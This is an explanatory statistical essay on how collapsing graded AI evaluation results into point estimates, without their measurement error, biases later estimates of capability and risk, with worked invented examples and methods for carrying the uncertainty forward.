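# How reducing graded AI evaluation results to point estimates affects later estimates of capability and risk

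## How graded answers become a risk estimate

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks and grade its outputs. Developers, governments and outside researchers use the grades to compare models and to judge whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

A program can grade some tasks, such as a sum or code with tests attached. Many tasks that matter for safety have no answer key, because an output such as a plan for a laboratory procedure can be right in many different ways. Evaluators grade these outputs against a rubric, a written scale that lists what an answer must contain to reach each level. The grader, or judge, may be a human expert but is now often another language model, since experts are slow and expensive. A graded judgement is one mark given to one output.

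The evaluator turns these marks into a pass rate for each task, the share of attempts the judge marked as successful, and averages the pass rates into one score for the model. Then somebody, often in a different organisation, fits a trend through the scores of successive models, compares the score with a threshold in a safety policy, or enters it in a risk model as the probability that one step of an attack succeeds. By this stage the score is often a point estimate, a single number without its uncertainty. An analysis that treats such numbers as exact is called a plug-in analysis. The alternative is uncertainty propagation, which carries the measurement error of the early stages into the final estimate.

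Current practice drops information about error early. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rule-of-thumb corrections. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) notes that the coding benchmark SWE-bench reports scores without a margin of error, and that several other benchmarks report a margin that covers only reruns of the same tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, representing ten governments and blocs, tells evaluators to run several trials per task, check AI judges against human marks and report uncertainty. It places the interpretation of results, the stage at which trend lines and risk models are used,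 outside its scope.

### An invented case

The numbers in this example are made up. A developer wants to know how often its model gives workable instructions for a certain kind of laboratory task. It writes 50 tasks and has the model attempt each one 4 times, which makes 200 answers. An AI judge grades each answer from 0 to 4, and the developer counts a 3 or a 4 as a pass. The developer's safety policy requires extra safeguards if the model's success rate on tasks of this kind is 45% or more. Of the 200 answers, 80 pass, so the model's score is 40%, which is below the 45% threshold.

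Information drops out at four points on the way to that conclusion.

Applying a pass mark discards some of the information in the grades. An answer graded 2 and an answer graded 0 both fail, although the first may lack a single ingredient and the second may be gibberish. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* describes a biology benchmark on which a model passes a task by earning 70% of the rubric's credit. The best model earned an average rubric score of 0.576 and passed 36.1% of the tasks. Both numbers are correct, but a risk model would give a different estimate depending on which one it used.

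The next step discards the judge's uncertainty by keeping only its most likely mark. Suppose the judge gives an answer a 45% probability of being level 2, 40% of being level 3 and 15% of being level 4. The most likely mark is 2, so the answer fails, even though by the same probabilities it has a 55% chance of deserving a pass.

Then the developer averages the attempts. The 80 passes fall like this:

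| Attempts passed, out of 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 18 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 7 |

Seven tasks, each passed in two of four attempts, go into the next stage as "0.5", the same score that 50 passes in 100 attempts would give. Four attempts are much weaker evidence than a hundred, and Bayesian statistics can quantify the difference. It starts from a prior, the spread of probability over possible pass rates before the data come in, and updates it to a posterior, the spread after the data. With a flat prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, two passes in four attempts give a posterior with 95% of the probability between about 15% and 85%. For the 18 tasks with no passes, 95% of the probability lies below 45%, which is far from showing that the model cannot do them. *HiBayES*, which introduces the UK AI Security Institute's framework of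 the same name for modelling evaluation results, criticises simple tests on "pre-averaged data" for ignoring the layered structure of repeats within tasks and tasks within domains.

Last, somebody compares 40% with 45% as though 40% were a known fact. The usual remedy is a standard error, which measures how far the score would typically wander if the developer repeated the whole exercise with fresh tasks and fresh attempts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the plain formula: take the standard deviation of the task scores and divide by the square root of the number of tasks. Here that is 0.375 divided by √50, or 5.3 percentage points. A 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so from about 30% to 50%. (Treating the 200 answers as 200 independent draws would give a standard error of only 3.5 points. Miller warns against this, because four attempts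 at one task are not four separate tasks.)

With a flat prior and a bell-shaped approximation, the posterior probability that the true rate is 45% or more is about 17%. The plug-in analysis in effect sets this probability to zero. The policy's authors should decide whether a 17% chance triggers the safeguards, but they cannot do so if they receive only the 40% estimate.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

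Even the 17% is too simple, because it is based on the assumption that the judge is right on average. At least five things could have changed the score, and they need different remedies.

One source of uncertainty is the choice of tasks. Miller treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on questions like them. Generalized accuracy has the wider uncertainty interval, and two models can differ clearly on benchmark accuracy without differing clearly on generalized accuracy. In the invented example, the standard error is 2.6 points for these 50 tasks but 5.3 points for tasks of this kind. A safety policy nearly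 always concerns the wider population, so the larger figure is the relevant one. Even that figure can be too small if some tasks are closely related. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

Repeating each task reduces the error that comes from chance variation between attempts. The hypothetical developer's standard error would have been about 7 points with one attempt per task. It is 5.3 with four attempts and would still be 4.6 with a thousand, because the choice of tasks also contributes error. Some evaluators try to eliminate the variation between attempts by setting the model's sampling temperature, which controls randomness in its output, to zero. Miller advises against this. In his true/false example, it rounds each question's probability of success to 0 or 1, which triples the smallest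 achievable variance.

Judges are also inconsistent with themselves. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026), an AI judge agreed with itself on 86% of repeated verdicts. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran one judge ten times over 200 outputs per task. The average score varied little between runs compared with the full spread of models, but by about as much as the gap between neighbours in the ranking. This inconsistency therefore matters when comparing models with similar scores, but hardly at all when telling a strong model from a weak one. Random errors do not always cancel out, though. If only 20 of 200 answers are good and a judge gets 10% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones wrong, it rejects 2 good answers and accepts 18 bad ones, so it counts 36 good answers instead of 20.

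Systematic judge error, such as consistent leniency, is worse, because repeating the grading and taking the median doesn't remove it. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe a real chain much like the invented one, which they built at what is now the AI Security Institute. Their task asked for instructions to genetically engineer a petunia. An AI grader scored each answer ten times on a scale from 0 to 10, and they called an answer "feasible" if its median score was at least 5. By that measure, 86% of the answers from o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, were feasible. Domain experts then regraded a small sample of the "feasible" answers, from several models, and marked down more than 70% of them. One common error was that the grader accepted a generic piece of carrier DNA where the rubric required a named one.

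It seems fairly clear that the 86% is too high, but it would be wrong to cut it by 70%. The experts saw only answers that the grader had passed, so they could not find good answers that it had failed, and an answer they marked lower could still score 5 or more.

In the invented example, suppose the judge passes 90% of good answers (its true positive rate) and 20% of bad ones (its false positive rate). If 57 of the 200 answers are good, it passes about 51 of them and about 29 of the other 143, which again totals 80. The true share of good answers is then around 29%, just below the interval from 30% to 50%, and the model is further under the policy's threshold than its measured score of 40% indicates. A judge that wrongly failed too many good answers could make a model that was over the threshold appear to be under it.

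Finally, the evaluator could have picked another judge or worded its instructions differently. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, different judges agreed on 76% of items, compared with 86% for one judge with itself. Messing had three judges grade 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall leniency accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, their disagreements over particular items for another 16.7%, and the wording of the prompt for under 0.5%. Three judges is a small sample for estimating these shares, but *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports an even larger share for leniency on MT-Bench, a test of chat models, where it accounted for over 94% of the variance in the benchmark score at the default setting. The scenario mattered more than the judge for a single answer, but averaging over many scenarios reduces the variance due to scenarios without reducing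 the variance due to the judge's leniency.

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) seems to find the opposite, since chance variation between a model's responses was 1.6 to 3.1 times as large as variation from grading. But the benchmark uses a fixed panel of three judges, and any leniency the judges share cannot appear as variation between runs. The result is a good reason to spend money on more responses once the panel is chosen, but it isn't evidence that a different panel would have given the same score.

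This last source also makes intervals unreliable, and more data make the problem worse. An interval's coverage is how often intervals built by the same method contain the true value, which for a 95% interval should be 95% of the time. Messing simulated the usual method, with one judge and one prompt, on matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Coverage was reasonable at 100 matches but fell to 78% at 2,000, because the interval kept narrowing around that one judge's opinion. The "true value" in the simulation was the average over three judges and five prompts, so the 78% measures how well one judge stands in for that panel, but not how well the panel stands in for people.

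### What gets passed on

We distinguish these things using notation that follows *The potential and perils of preprocessing* (Blocker and Meng, 2013). This statistics paper is about gene chips and telescopes, but its set-up fits AI evaluation closely.

Y stands for the raw marks: in the invented case, the judge's 200 scores from 0 to 4. X stands for the true quantities behind them, here the marks that a perfect grader would have given. θ (theta) is the final quantity that somebody wants, such as the model's real success rate on tasks of this kind, or the slope of a trend. T is the summary of Y that the first analyst hands to the second. Blocker and Meng add ξ (xi) for features of the measuring instrument that nobody wants for their own sake, which here means the judge's error rates. They then assume that the whole splits into two parts:

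p(Y, X | θ, ξ) = p(Y | X, ξ) · p(X | θ)

The right-hand factor describes how true results arise from the model's capability, including the effects of task choice and random variation between attempts. All the judge's errors belong in the left-hand factor, which describes grading. This split requires that the judge's marks depend on capability only through the answers' true quality. That assumption could fail if the judge is more lenient with fluent answers and more capable models write more fluently.

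Blocker and Meng use "multiphase" for any analysis that runs several procedures, each on the output of the one before, with information passing between them "in an arbitrary form". The term therefore includes plug-in analysis, such as when an evaluator passes on only a score of 40%. Good multiphase practice differs from bad in what T contains.

In the invented case, T could be the number 40%, 40% with a standard error of 5.3 points, the table of passes per task, or all 200 marks plus a calibration set of answers marked by both the judge and a trusted grader. In a simple example from Blocker and Meng, an analyst who receives only estimates can take their plain average, while one who also receives standard errors can give the more precise estimates more weight. But a standard error helps only with the errors it includes, and the 5.3 points don't account for whether the judge is too lenient.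 The team that ran the judge has that information, and the forecaster can't recover it unless the team includes it in T. Keeping the full logs, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends, at least lets someone go back to Y later, perhaps to fit one joint model to all the data.

Relying on point estimates has misled researchers in other sciences. Blocker and Meng describe studies of star-forming dust clouds in which astronomers estimated each cloud's temperature and a property of its spectrum from the same observations, then correlated the two sets of point estimates. They found a negative correlation with narrow intervals, which contradicted existing theory, and other researchers tried to explain it. Kelly and colleagues later reanalysed the data, modelling the measurement error and the relationship together, and concluded that the estimation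 procedure had produced the negative sign.

Mathematics can partly answer whether point estimates bias later estimates of AI capability and risk, by showing how large the bias must be when the errors take a known form. The rest has to be tested empirically. In controlled tests of AI graders, researchers have trusted human marks and can measure how far the results of each way of handling the grader's output are from them. Forecasts allow an even more direct check, because researchers can predict from a few attempts how often a model will fail over many, then run the many attempts and compare. Reanalyses of published data restore the omitted error and check whether a ranking or trend survives. They can show that a conclusion is fragile, but usually not which version is right, because there is no true value to compare against. Applied risk assessments are closest to the decisions people have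 to make, but they are even harder to check because the harm they estimate has mostly not happened.

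## What the mathematics predicts when measurement error is dropped

The effect of dropping measurement error depends on how the later analysis uses the score. An interval can be too narrow, an average can shift, a slope can flatten, the probability of a long chain of events can be wrong by a factor of nearly three, and two unrelated quantities can appear related. These results follow from short calculations. The errors can make an AI model look safer than it is, but several make it look more dangerous. Numbers without a named source are invented examples.

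### Errors that every item shares

Suppose a judge marks N answers, each to a different task, and half of them pass. The evaluator reports a standard error of √(0.25/N), which falls as N grows. But the evaluator could have picked another judge, and suppose that the plausible judges differ in overall leniency with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The chosen judge's leniency moves the score by the same amount whether it marks 100 answers or 10,000. The two errors are independent, so their variances add:

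variance of the score = 0.25/N + 0.03²

Only the sampling error shrinks as answers are added. With 400 answers, the reported standard error is 2.5 points, but including the 3-point measurement error raises it to √(2.5² + 3²), or 3.9 points. The evaluator's 95% interval extends 1.96 × 2.5 = 4.9 points either side of the score, which is only 1.25 actual standard errors. If the error is normally distributed, that interval contains the true score about 79% of the time.

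| Answers marked | Reported standard error (points) | Actual standard error (points) | Coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 91% |
| 400 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 25% |

As the evaluator pays for more answers, the score becomes slightly more accurate, but its interval becomes much less trustworthy. The money would be better spent on more judges, since averaging over nine picked at random would cut the 3-point judge error to 1 point.

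Messing's general version of this formula divides each source of variance by the number of separate draws of that source. Adding tasks reduces the variance from differences between tasks, and adding prompt wordings reduces the variance from sensitivity to wording. Adding either answers or judges reduces the variance from judges' disagreement over particular answers, so that disagreement averages out in a long test even with one judge. A low agreement rate between judges therefore doesn't necessarily make the interval wrong. Two judges can disagree on a quarter of the answers and still arrive at the same pass rate if neither is more lenient overall.

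In one of Messing's simulations, an evaluator used one judge, one prompt and one temperature setting, and the 95% interval covered the true value 45% of the time with 20 items and 5% of the time with 2,000. With his variances, the two-part formula gives about 48% and 5%. Messing scaled the three shared sources to similar sizes to make each one's effect visible, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and aren't estimates for a typical benchmark. With variances closer to those in his real data, the shortfall in coverage was smaller but still serious. The usual interval covered the true value 80% of the time for safety classifications and 49% for ratings of political ideology, while intervals that included the other sources covered it 93% of the time for both.

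Only some items share certain errors, such as the questions about one passage in DROP. In the mathematics test MGSM, each of 250 problems appears in several languages, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error 1.88 times as large. Adding problems would reduce that error much more than adding translations.

Leaving out a shared error makes a score look more certain without changing the score itself, so a plug-in analysis understates the risk from models that appear safe and overstates it for models that appear dangerous. In the earlier invented case, a model scored 40% against a 45% threshold with a standard error of 5.3 points. Including a 3-point standard error for the choice of judge raises the total to 6.1 points, and the probability that the model is really at or over the threshold rises from 17% to about 21%. If the model had scored 50%, the same omission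 would have understated the chance that it was really below the threshold.

### Misclassified answers

A short formula gives the size of the shift that a judge's random mistakes cause. An answer can pass because it is good and the judge recognises it, which happens for a share TPR × (true rate) of all answers, where TPR is the judge's true positive rate. It can also pass because it is bad and the judge misses this, which happens for a share FPR × (1 − true rate), where FPR is the false positive rate. Adding these together and rearranging gives

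observed rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

Take a judge that passes 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones:

| True rate | 1% | 2% | 10% | 33.3% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 5.85% | 6.7% | 13.5% | 33.3% | 73% |

When the true rate is 1%, about 85% of the passes are mistakes.

The errors cancel when the true rate equals FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR), which is one third for this judge. The observed rate is too high below that point and too low above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) states that the raw rate deviates from the true one whenever the judge is imperfect, which is true except at this point. The paper's example is a judge that fails 10% of correct answers and passes 30% of incorrect ones. Its errors cancel at a true accuracy of 75%, so it overstates the accuracy of every model below that.

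If a "pass" means that the model did something dangerous, and such behavior is rare, the raw pass rate overstates the risk, here by nearly a factor of six. But it understates growth. When the true rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the observed rate rises by only about 15%, from 5.85% to 6.7%. Someone relying on the raw rate will therefore be too alarmed when comparing it with a threshold and not alarmed enough when watching for a rapid increase.

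If the judge has the same error rates for two models, it also shrinks the gap between them, multiplying it by TPR − FPR, or 0.85, but leaves them in the right order. If its error rates differ between the models, the order can be wrong. Suppose model A's true rate is 50% and model B's is 52%, but the judge passes 10% of A's bad answers and only 5% of B's because A writes more fluently. The observed rates are then 50% for A and 49.2% for B. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that in near-ties even a modest remaining bias can produce a false claim about which model is better. It tells evaluators not to use one set of judge error rates for several models without justifying it.

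An evaluator can apply the formula to the threshold instead of the score. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test this way whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. They call an output "positive" when it fails, so their true positive rate is the share of failures the judge catches, but the algebra is the same. With the judge above and a limit of 1%, they would compare the failure rate the judge reports with 5.85%.

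They then lower this figure to allow for uncertainty, because the evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set. The allowance has three parts, one for the number of outputs the judge marked and one for each estimated error rate. Having the judge mark more outputs shrinks only the first part. With a calibration set of 100 outputs, nearly all of them sound, the false positive rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, while an increase in the true rate from 1% to 2% raises the observed rate by only 0.85 points. By their formula, a model could pass only if the judge flagged fewer than about 2.2% of its outputs, but this judge would flag about 5% of a flawless model's outputs. The test is valid in that it seldom certifies a model that is over the limit, but with these numbers it would hardly ever certify any model, because the judge's error rates aren't known precisely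 enough to correct for them.

### Noisy scores as predictors

Benchmark scores often serve as inputs to another estimate. Suppose a researcher wants to know how well a model's score on a biology benchmark predicts how well the model helps novices in a real laboratory. The researcher collects both numbers for a group of models and fits a line, with the benchmark score as the predictor.

Write each model's score as its true score plus a random error. Let τ² be the variance of the true scores across models and s² the variance of the errors. The slope of the fitted line is the covariance between predictor and outcome, divided by the variance of the predictor. A random error adds nothing on average to the covariance, but it does add s² to the variance. Therefore

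estimated slope = λ × true slope, where λ = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Statisticians call λ the "reliability ratio" and the slope's shrinkage "attenuation". If the true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement error has one of 5 points, λ is 10²/(10² + 5²), or 0.8. If ten more points on the benchmark really raise the novices' success rate by 6 points, the researcher will estimate an increase of 4.8 points on average.

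The ratio depends on the group of models as well as on the benchmark. Among models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the same benchmark has a λ of 0.5, and the researcher would estimate 3 points. If the standard deviation is 25 points, λ is 0.96 and the researcher can ignore the problem.

The flattened line is accurate for the average model, but its error grows with distance from the average. For a model with a true score 30 points above average, it predicts a success rate 14.4 points above average instead of 18. For a model 30 points below average, it predicts a rate 3.6 points too high. Safety analysts usually want to know about models more capable than those they have already studied, so attenuation tends to understate risk. The flattened line does give the best straight-line prediction for another model from the same population scored with the same amount of noise,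 because a high score is partly luck and the prediction should allow for that. It goes wrong when the new model is outside the old range or is measured more precisely.

Random error in the outcome scatters the points around the line, which makes the slope less certain but leaves it right on average. One of the most common uses of benchmark scores is to plot them against the models' release dates. The dates are exact, so a straight line fitted to noisy scores has the right slope on average, provided the errors don't change over time. Reversing the regression to predict the date on which models will reach some score makes the noisy score the predictor, which flattens the slope.

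Some errors in the predictor make the estimated slope steeper. The judge in the previous example shrinks the differences between scores to 0.85 times their true size. If it added no random noise, the researcher would estimate a slope 18% too steep. With both the shrinkage and the 5 points of noise, the estimate would be about 0.87 times the true slope, compared with 0.8 from the noise alone. The two errors partly cancel here, but researchers can't rely on that. If the regression also includes a second predictor correlated with the first, such as the computing power used in training, noise in the first can bias the second's coefficient up or down.

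Economists have the same problem when they use AI to turn text or images into variables. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (2024) concludes that treating these variables as ordinary data in a regression produces biased coefficients and invalid confidence intervals. How much this matters depends on how large the measurement error is relative to the sampling error, which comes from having a limited number of cases.

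In the laboratory example, the true slope is 0.6 and attenuation lowers the estimate by 0.12 however many models the researcher has. If the novices' results also scatter by 10 points around the true line, the standard error of the slope with 20 models is about 0.21. That is larger than the bias, so a 95% interval still covers the true slope about 91% of the time. With 500 models, the standard error is about 0.04 and coverage falls to about 17%. Studies of frontier models rarely have more than a few dozen to work with, so their intervals probably still cover the true slope most of the time, though the central estimate is too low. Regression calibration and similar methods use an estimate of λ to correct for the attenuation.

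### Probabilities built from several steps

Risk models often multiply probabilities. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the attacker's AI model succeeds at each step with probability either 0.3 or 0.7, which the analyst considers equally likely. A plug-in analysis uses the average, 0.5, which gives the whole attack a success probability of 0.5⁵, or 3.1%.

But if the rate is 0.3, the attack succeeds 0.24% of the time, and if it is 0.7, the attack succeeds 16.8% of the time. The average of those is 8.5%. The plug-in answer is too low because p⁵ curves upwards, so the attack gains more from a high rate than it loses from a low one. For moderate uncertainty, a standard approximation gives the size of the gap. If m is the average rate and f is the function applied to it,

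average of f(p) ≈ f(m) + ½ × f″(m) × variance of p

Here the curvature, f″, is 20m³ = 2.5, and the variance is 0.04. The correction is half their product, or 5 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 3.1% to 8.1%, close to the exact 8.5%.

A small number of attempts can produce an error of this size. The model in the earlier example passed some tasks in two of four attempts. With a flat prior on the success rate for such a task, the posterior probability that a model succeeds at all five steps, each with that same unknown rate, is 8.3%. With 50 passes in 100 attempts, it would be 3.4%. A plug-in analysis uses 0.5 in both cases and gets 3.1%.

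All of this assumes that the five steps share one unknown rate. If each step has its own rate, and learning one would not change the analyst's estimates of the others, the average of the product equals the product of the averages and 3.1% is exactly right. Often, though, the uncertainties are linked. If the model turns out to be better than expected at ordering materials, the analyst should often expect it to be better at troubleshooting too, because general ability affects many steps, and so does the leniency of a judge that graded all of them. A simulation that draws each step's rate separately misses this link, so even though it carries uncertainty through to the end, it will give a wide interval around the same average of 3.1%.

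Other functions curve the other way, which makes the plug-in estimate too high. If the attacker needs only one success in five tries, the plug-in probability is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. The correct average is 91.5%, because all five tries fail about 17% of the time if the rate is 0.3. Uncertainty about a shared rate therefore makes a long chain more likely to succeed than the plug-in estimate implies, and makes at least one success in repeated tries less likely. The same curvature affects forecasts of rare failures over many attempts.

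### Relationships that come from the estimation

In the dust-cloud studies that Blocker and Meng describe, the spectral index appeared to fall as temperature rose. This index describes how the dust's emission changes with wavelength and gives some indication of the grains' size and make-up. Temperature and index are both estimated from the same brightness measurements, in which a slightly hotter cloud with a lower index looks much like a slightly cooler cloud with a higher index. Noise that makes the temperature estimate too high will therefore usually make the index estimate too low.

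Each estimate is the true value plus an error, and when the errors are independent of the true values,

covariance of the estimates = covariance of the true values + covariance of the errors

In this case the last term is negative. Collecting more points narrows the interval around the wrong value but doesn't remove the term, which is why the spurious correlations looked statistically significant.

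Kelly, Shetty and colleagues (2012), in *Dust SEDs in the era of Herschel and Planck*, tested this on simulated clouds with known true values. They compared the traditional least-squares fit, which estimates each point separately, with a hierarchical model, which jointly estimates the individual points and the spread of true values across them. For a cool source, the true rank correlation between temperature and index was 0.33. The least-squares estimates had a correlation of −0.45, while the hierarchical model gave 0.23, with an uncertainty of 0.08. For a warmer source, the true correlation was 0.10, least squares gave −0.34 and the hierarchical model gave 0.07.

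Another simulation used data with a real negative correlation, to check that the hierarchical model wasn't simply biased towards positive estimates. The true correlation was −0.28, and the hierarchical model estimated −0.27, while least squares exaggerated it to −0.38. The hierarchical model was less accurate when the two quantities were almost perfectly correlated. It estimated 0.88 when the true correlation was 0.99, but least squares gave −0.71.

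For CB244, a real cloud, least squares gave a correlation of −0.68 and the hierarchical model gave 0.33. Kelly and colleagues left the noisiest points out of only the least-squares analysis, so the comparison isn't exact, but leaving them out should have reduced the least-squares bias. Nobody knows the true correlation in CB244. As an indirect check, Kelly and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the brightness measurements and used each method to predict them from the rest. The hierarchical model's typical error was about 40% smaller. *Bayesian method for the analysis of the dust emission* (2013) reports a similar pattern, with a least-squares slope of −1.3 ± 0.5 and a Bayesian slope of 0.28 ± 0.29. The Bayesian slope is compatible with no relationship, so it's sensible to conclude from that study that the negative trend was unsupported, but not that the true trend is positive.

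AI evaluations can produce correlated errors in several ways. Suppose one judge grades models on two unrelated abilities, and the true scores on each have a standard deviation of 5 points across models. If how much the judge likes each model's writing style adds the same error to both of its scores, and that error also has a standard deviation of 5 points, the two sets of scores will have a correlation of 0.5. A researcher might conclude that one general ability explains both.

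Measurement error can also create a false negative relationship. Suppose a developer tests a group of models before and after extra training, then asks whether the weaker models improved more. A model that was unlucky on the first test gets a low starting score and, for the same reason, a large apparent improvement. If true starting scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, each test's error has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the training helps every model equally, a model that scores 10 points below average on the first test will, on average, appear to gain 2 points more than the group. Whether such errors overstate or understate risk depends on which quantities falsely appear related.

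### When a point estimate loses nothing

For the simplest use of a score, averaging over sampled tasks, the ordinary standard error already includes more than it appears to. Miller splits the variance of an average over n tasks into two parts:

variance of the average = (variance of the tasks' true pass rates + average variance from chance within a task) / n

The standard deviation of the observed task scores already includes both the differences between tasks and the effect of chance, so an evaluator doesn't have to separate them. Suppose that tasks' true pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the model attempts each task once. Every observed score is 0 or 1, half of them are 1, and their variance is 1/4. In Miller's calculation, the differences between tasks contribute 1/12 and chance contributes 1/6, which add up to the same 1/4.

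The same holds for a judge's random inconsistency, as long as its errors on different tasks are unrelated. These errors increase the spread of the task scores, so the standard error already includes them. In the earlier invented example, the developer could reduce each task's four attempts to a single pass rate and lose nothing for this purpose. An analyst who added a separate allowance for variation between attempts or for random judge noise would count that variation twice and make the interval too wide.

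This works only if the final quantity is a plain average, the evaluator sampled the tasks independently, and no error is shared across all the tasks. The standard error doesn't reflect a judge's leniency, because leniency shifts every task score together without spreading them out. It also doesn't correct the bias from misclassification. If a judge passes 5% of bad answers at random, the result is an interval of the right width centered on a rate that is too high.

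An error shared by two models affects a comparison between them less than it affects their individual scores. If the same judge grades both models and is equally lenient to each, the leniency cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other, so the ranking can be right even when both scores are too high. Messing therefore omits the effect of prompt wording from the formula for deciding which model scores higher, but includes it in the formula for deciding whether a model scores above 80%.

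Passing on only averages and standard errors can make a comparison between two models less precise than it should be. Suppose a second model attempts the same 50 tasks, its score also has a standard error of 5.3 points, and the two models tend to score low on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between their task scores. An analyst who has only the averages and standard errors will calculate a standard error of 7.5 points for the difference. One who has the task scores can subtract them task by task, as Miller recommends, and get 5.3. The first analyst's interval is too wide, which could easily lead them to miss a real increase in a dangerous capability.

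For a single task with independent pass/fail marks, the number of passes and the number of attempts contain all the information the marks provide about the pass rate. Reducing "pass, fail, fail, pass" to "2 out of 4" is therefore harmless, but reducing it to "0.5" discards the number of attempts, which an analyst needs for the five-step calculation above. A point estimate can also be good enough when there is plenty of data, as with the 50 passes in 100 attempts. And if an analyst wants only the median of the final answer, and that answer always rises with the one uncertain input, using the input's median gives the right result however curved the relationship is.

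More information can even make an estimate worse. Blocker and Meng point out that standard errors help the next analyst only if they are correct and the analyst knows how to use them. Analysts often weight each estimate by one over its variance. But the textbook variance of a pass rate is zero when all attempts pass or all fail, as they do on 25 of the 50 tasks in the invented case. Those 25 tasks would get all the weight. The model passed all four attempts on seven of them and none on the other 18, so its score would fall from 40% to 28%.

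## Methods that pass uncertainty from one stage to the next

An evaluator and a forecaster who work separately can still avoid most of these errors if the evaluator passes on more than a score. The right additions depend on how the forecaster will use them, and some additions make the final estimate worse. As before, numbers without a named source are invented.

### Standard errors and likelihoods

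The simplest addition is a standard error. Suppose two tests measure the same ability of the same AI model. One gives a score of 40 with a standard error of 5, and the other gives 52 with a standard error of 10. The forecaster can weight each score x by one over its squared standard error s²:

combined score = Σ(x/s²) / Σ(1/s²), with standard error 1/√Σ(1/s²)

The weights are 0.04 and 0.01, so the combined score is 42.4 with a standard error of 4.5. A plain average would give 46 with a standard error of 5.6.

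The formula assumes that both tests measure the same quantity and that their errors are independent. If the tests measure slightly different abilities, the forecaster should add the variance of those differences to each s², which makes the weights more equal. If the same judge graded both tests and its leniency adds a further 3-point error to both scores, the combined standard error is √(20 + 9), or 5.4. The forecaster can't work this out from two separate standard errors, so the evaluator would also have to pass on the covariance.

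The standard errors can also depend on luck. Suppose two labs each have the same model attempt the same task ten times, and one lab sees 1 pass while the other sees 5. The usual variance estimate for a pass rate p over n attempts is p(1 − p)/n, which gives 0.009 for the first lab and 0.025 for the second. Weighting each lab's pass rate by the inverse of its variance gives a combined rate of 21%, although the model passed 6 of 20 attempts, or 30%. The estimated variance is smallest when p is near 0 or 1, so the lab with the unusually low result also appears more precise.

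The labs can avoid this by passing on a likelihood, which gives the probability of the observed data for every possible pass rate p. Here the two likelihoods are proportional to p(1 − p)⁹ and p⁵(1 − p)⁵. Multiplying them gives p⁶(1 − p)¹⁴, which peaks at 30%. Passing on an estimate with a standard error amounts to replacing the logarithm of the likelihood with a parabola around its peak. Blocker and Meng warn that this approximation can be good near each experiment's peak but poor at the peak of the combined likelihood, and that the errors can accumulate as an analyst combines more experiments.

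For pass counts, the number of passes and the number of attempts specify the whole likelihood. For a complicated judge, the likelihood might be a large piece of software that an analyst accustomed to ordinary regression would struggle to use. A posterior is easier to interpret, but if ten labs each start from the same informative prior and the forecaster multiplies their posteriors together, the prior counts ten times.

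### Plausible values

Another approach lets the forecaster keep using ordinary regression. *Measurement error as a missing data problem* (2019) points out that when researchers measure something with error, the true values are in effect missing data. They can therefore be handled with multiple imputation, which Donald Rubin set out in a 1987 book. This method fills each gap several times with random draws, so that the variation between the filled-in copies of the dataset reflects how uncertain the missing values are. In educational testing, where Robert Mislevy developed the method for students' abilities, the draws are called plausible values.

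The first analyst begins with the posterior for the true scores X given the raw marks Y and any background information about the test-takers:

p(X | Y, background) ∝ p(Y | X) · p(X | background)

The analyst draws M complete sets of true scores from this posterior and passes them on. The second analyst runs the usual regression M times, once on each set, as though its scores were exact. Rubin's rules then combine the results. The final estimate is the average of the M estimates, and its variance is

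total variance = W + (1 + 1/M) × B

W is the average of the M squared standard errors, B is the variance of the M estimates, and the 1/M term accounts for the limited number of draws. Junker, Schofield and Taylor (2012), in *The use of cognitive ability measures as explanatory variables in regression analysis*, report that agencies typically release five plausible values per person.

The draws can also pass on errors that several scores share. If the evaluator draws the judge's error rates once for each set and uses them to draw all the scores in that set, those scores will rise and fall together, as they would with a lenient or harsh judge. Averaging over draws also gives the right answer for curved functions. For the model that passed two of four attempts, averaging p⁵ over many draws gives 8.3% for the five-step attack.

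Averaging each person's draws, or plausible values, and then running one regression on the averages discards the uncertainty that the draws are meant to carry. Junker and colleagues describe an international study of wage inequality that treated the means and medians of people's plausible values as accurately measured skills.

Reading the draws as estimates for an individual test-taker is also a mistake, because the prior pulls them towards the average. *Recovering Nonlinear Functions of Latent Variables* (2026) measured this effect in simulations with 1,000 test-takers. For those whose true values were 1.5 to 2 units above average, the mean of the draws was about 0.4 units too low when the test's reliability was 0.80, and about 0.1 units too low when it was 0.94. Safety analysts often care most about the most capable AI model, whose draws are likely to be the furthest below its true value.

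### Regression calibration

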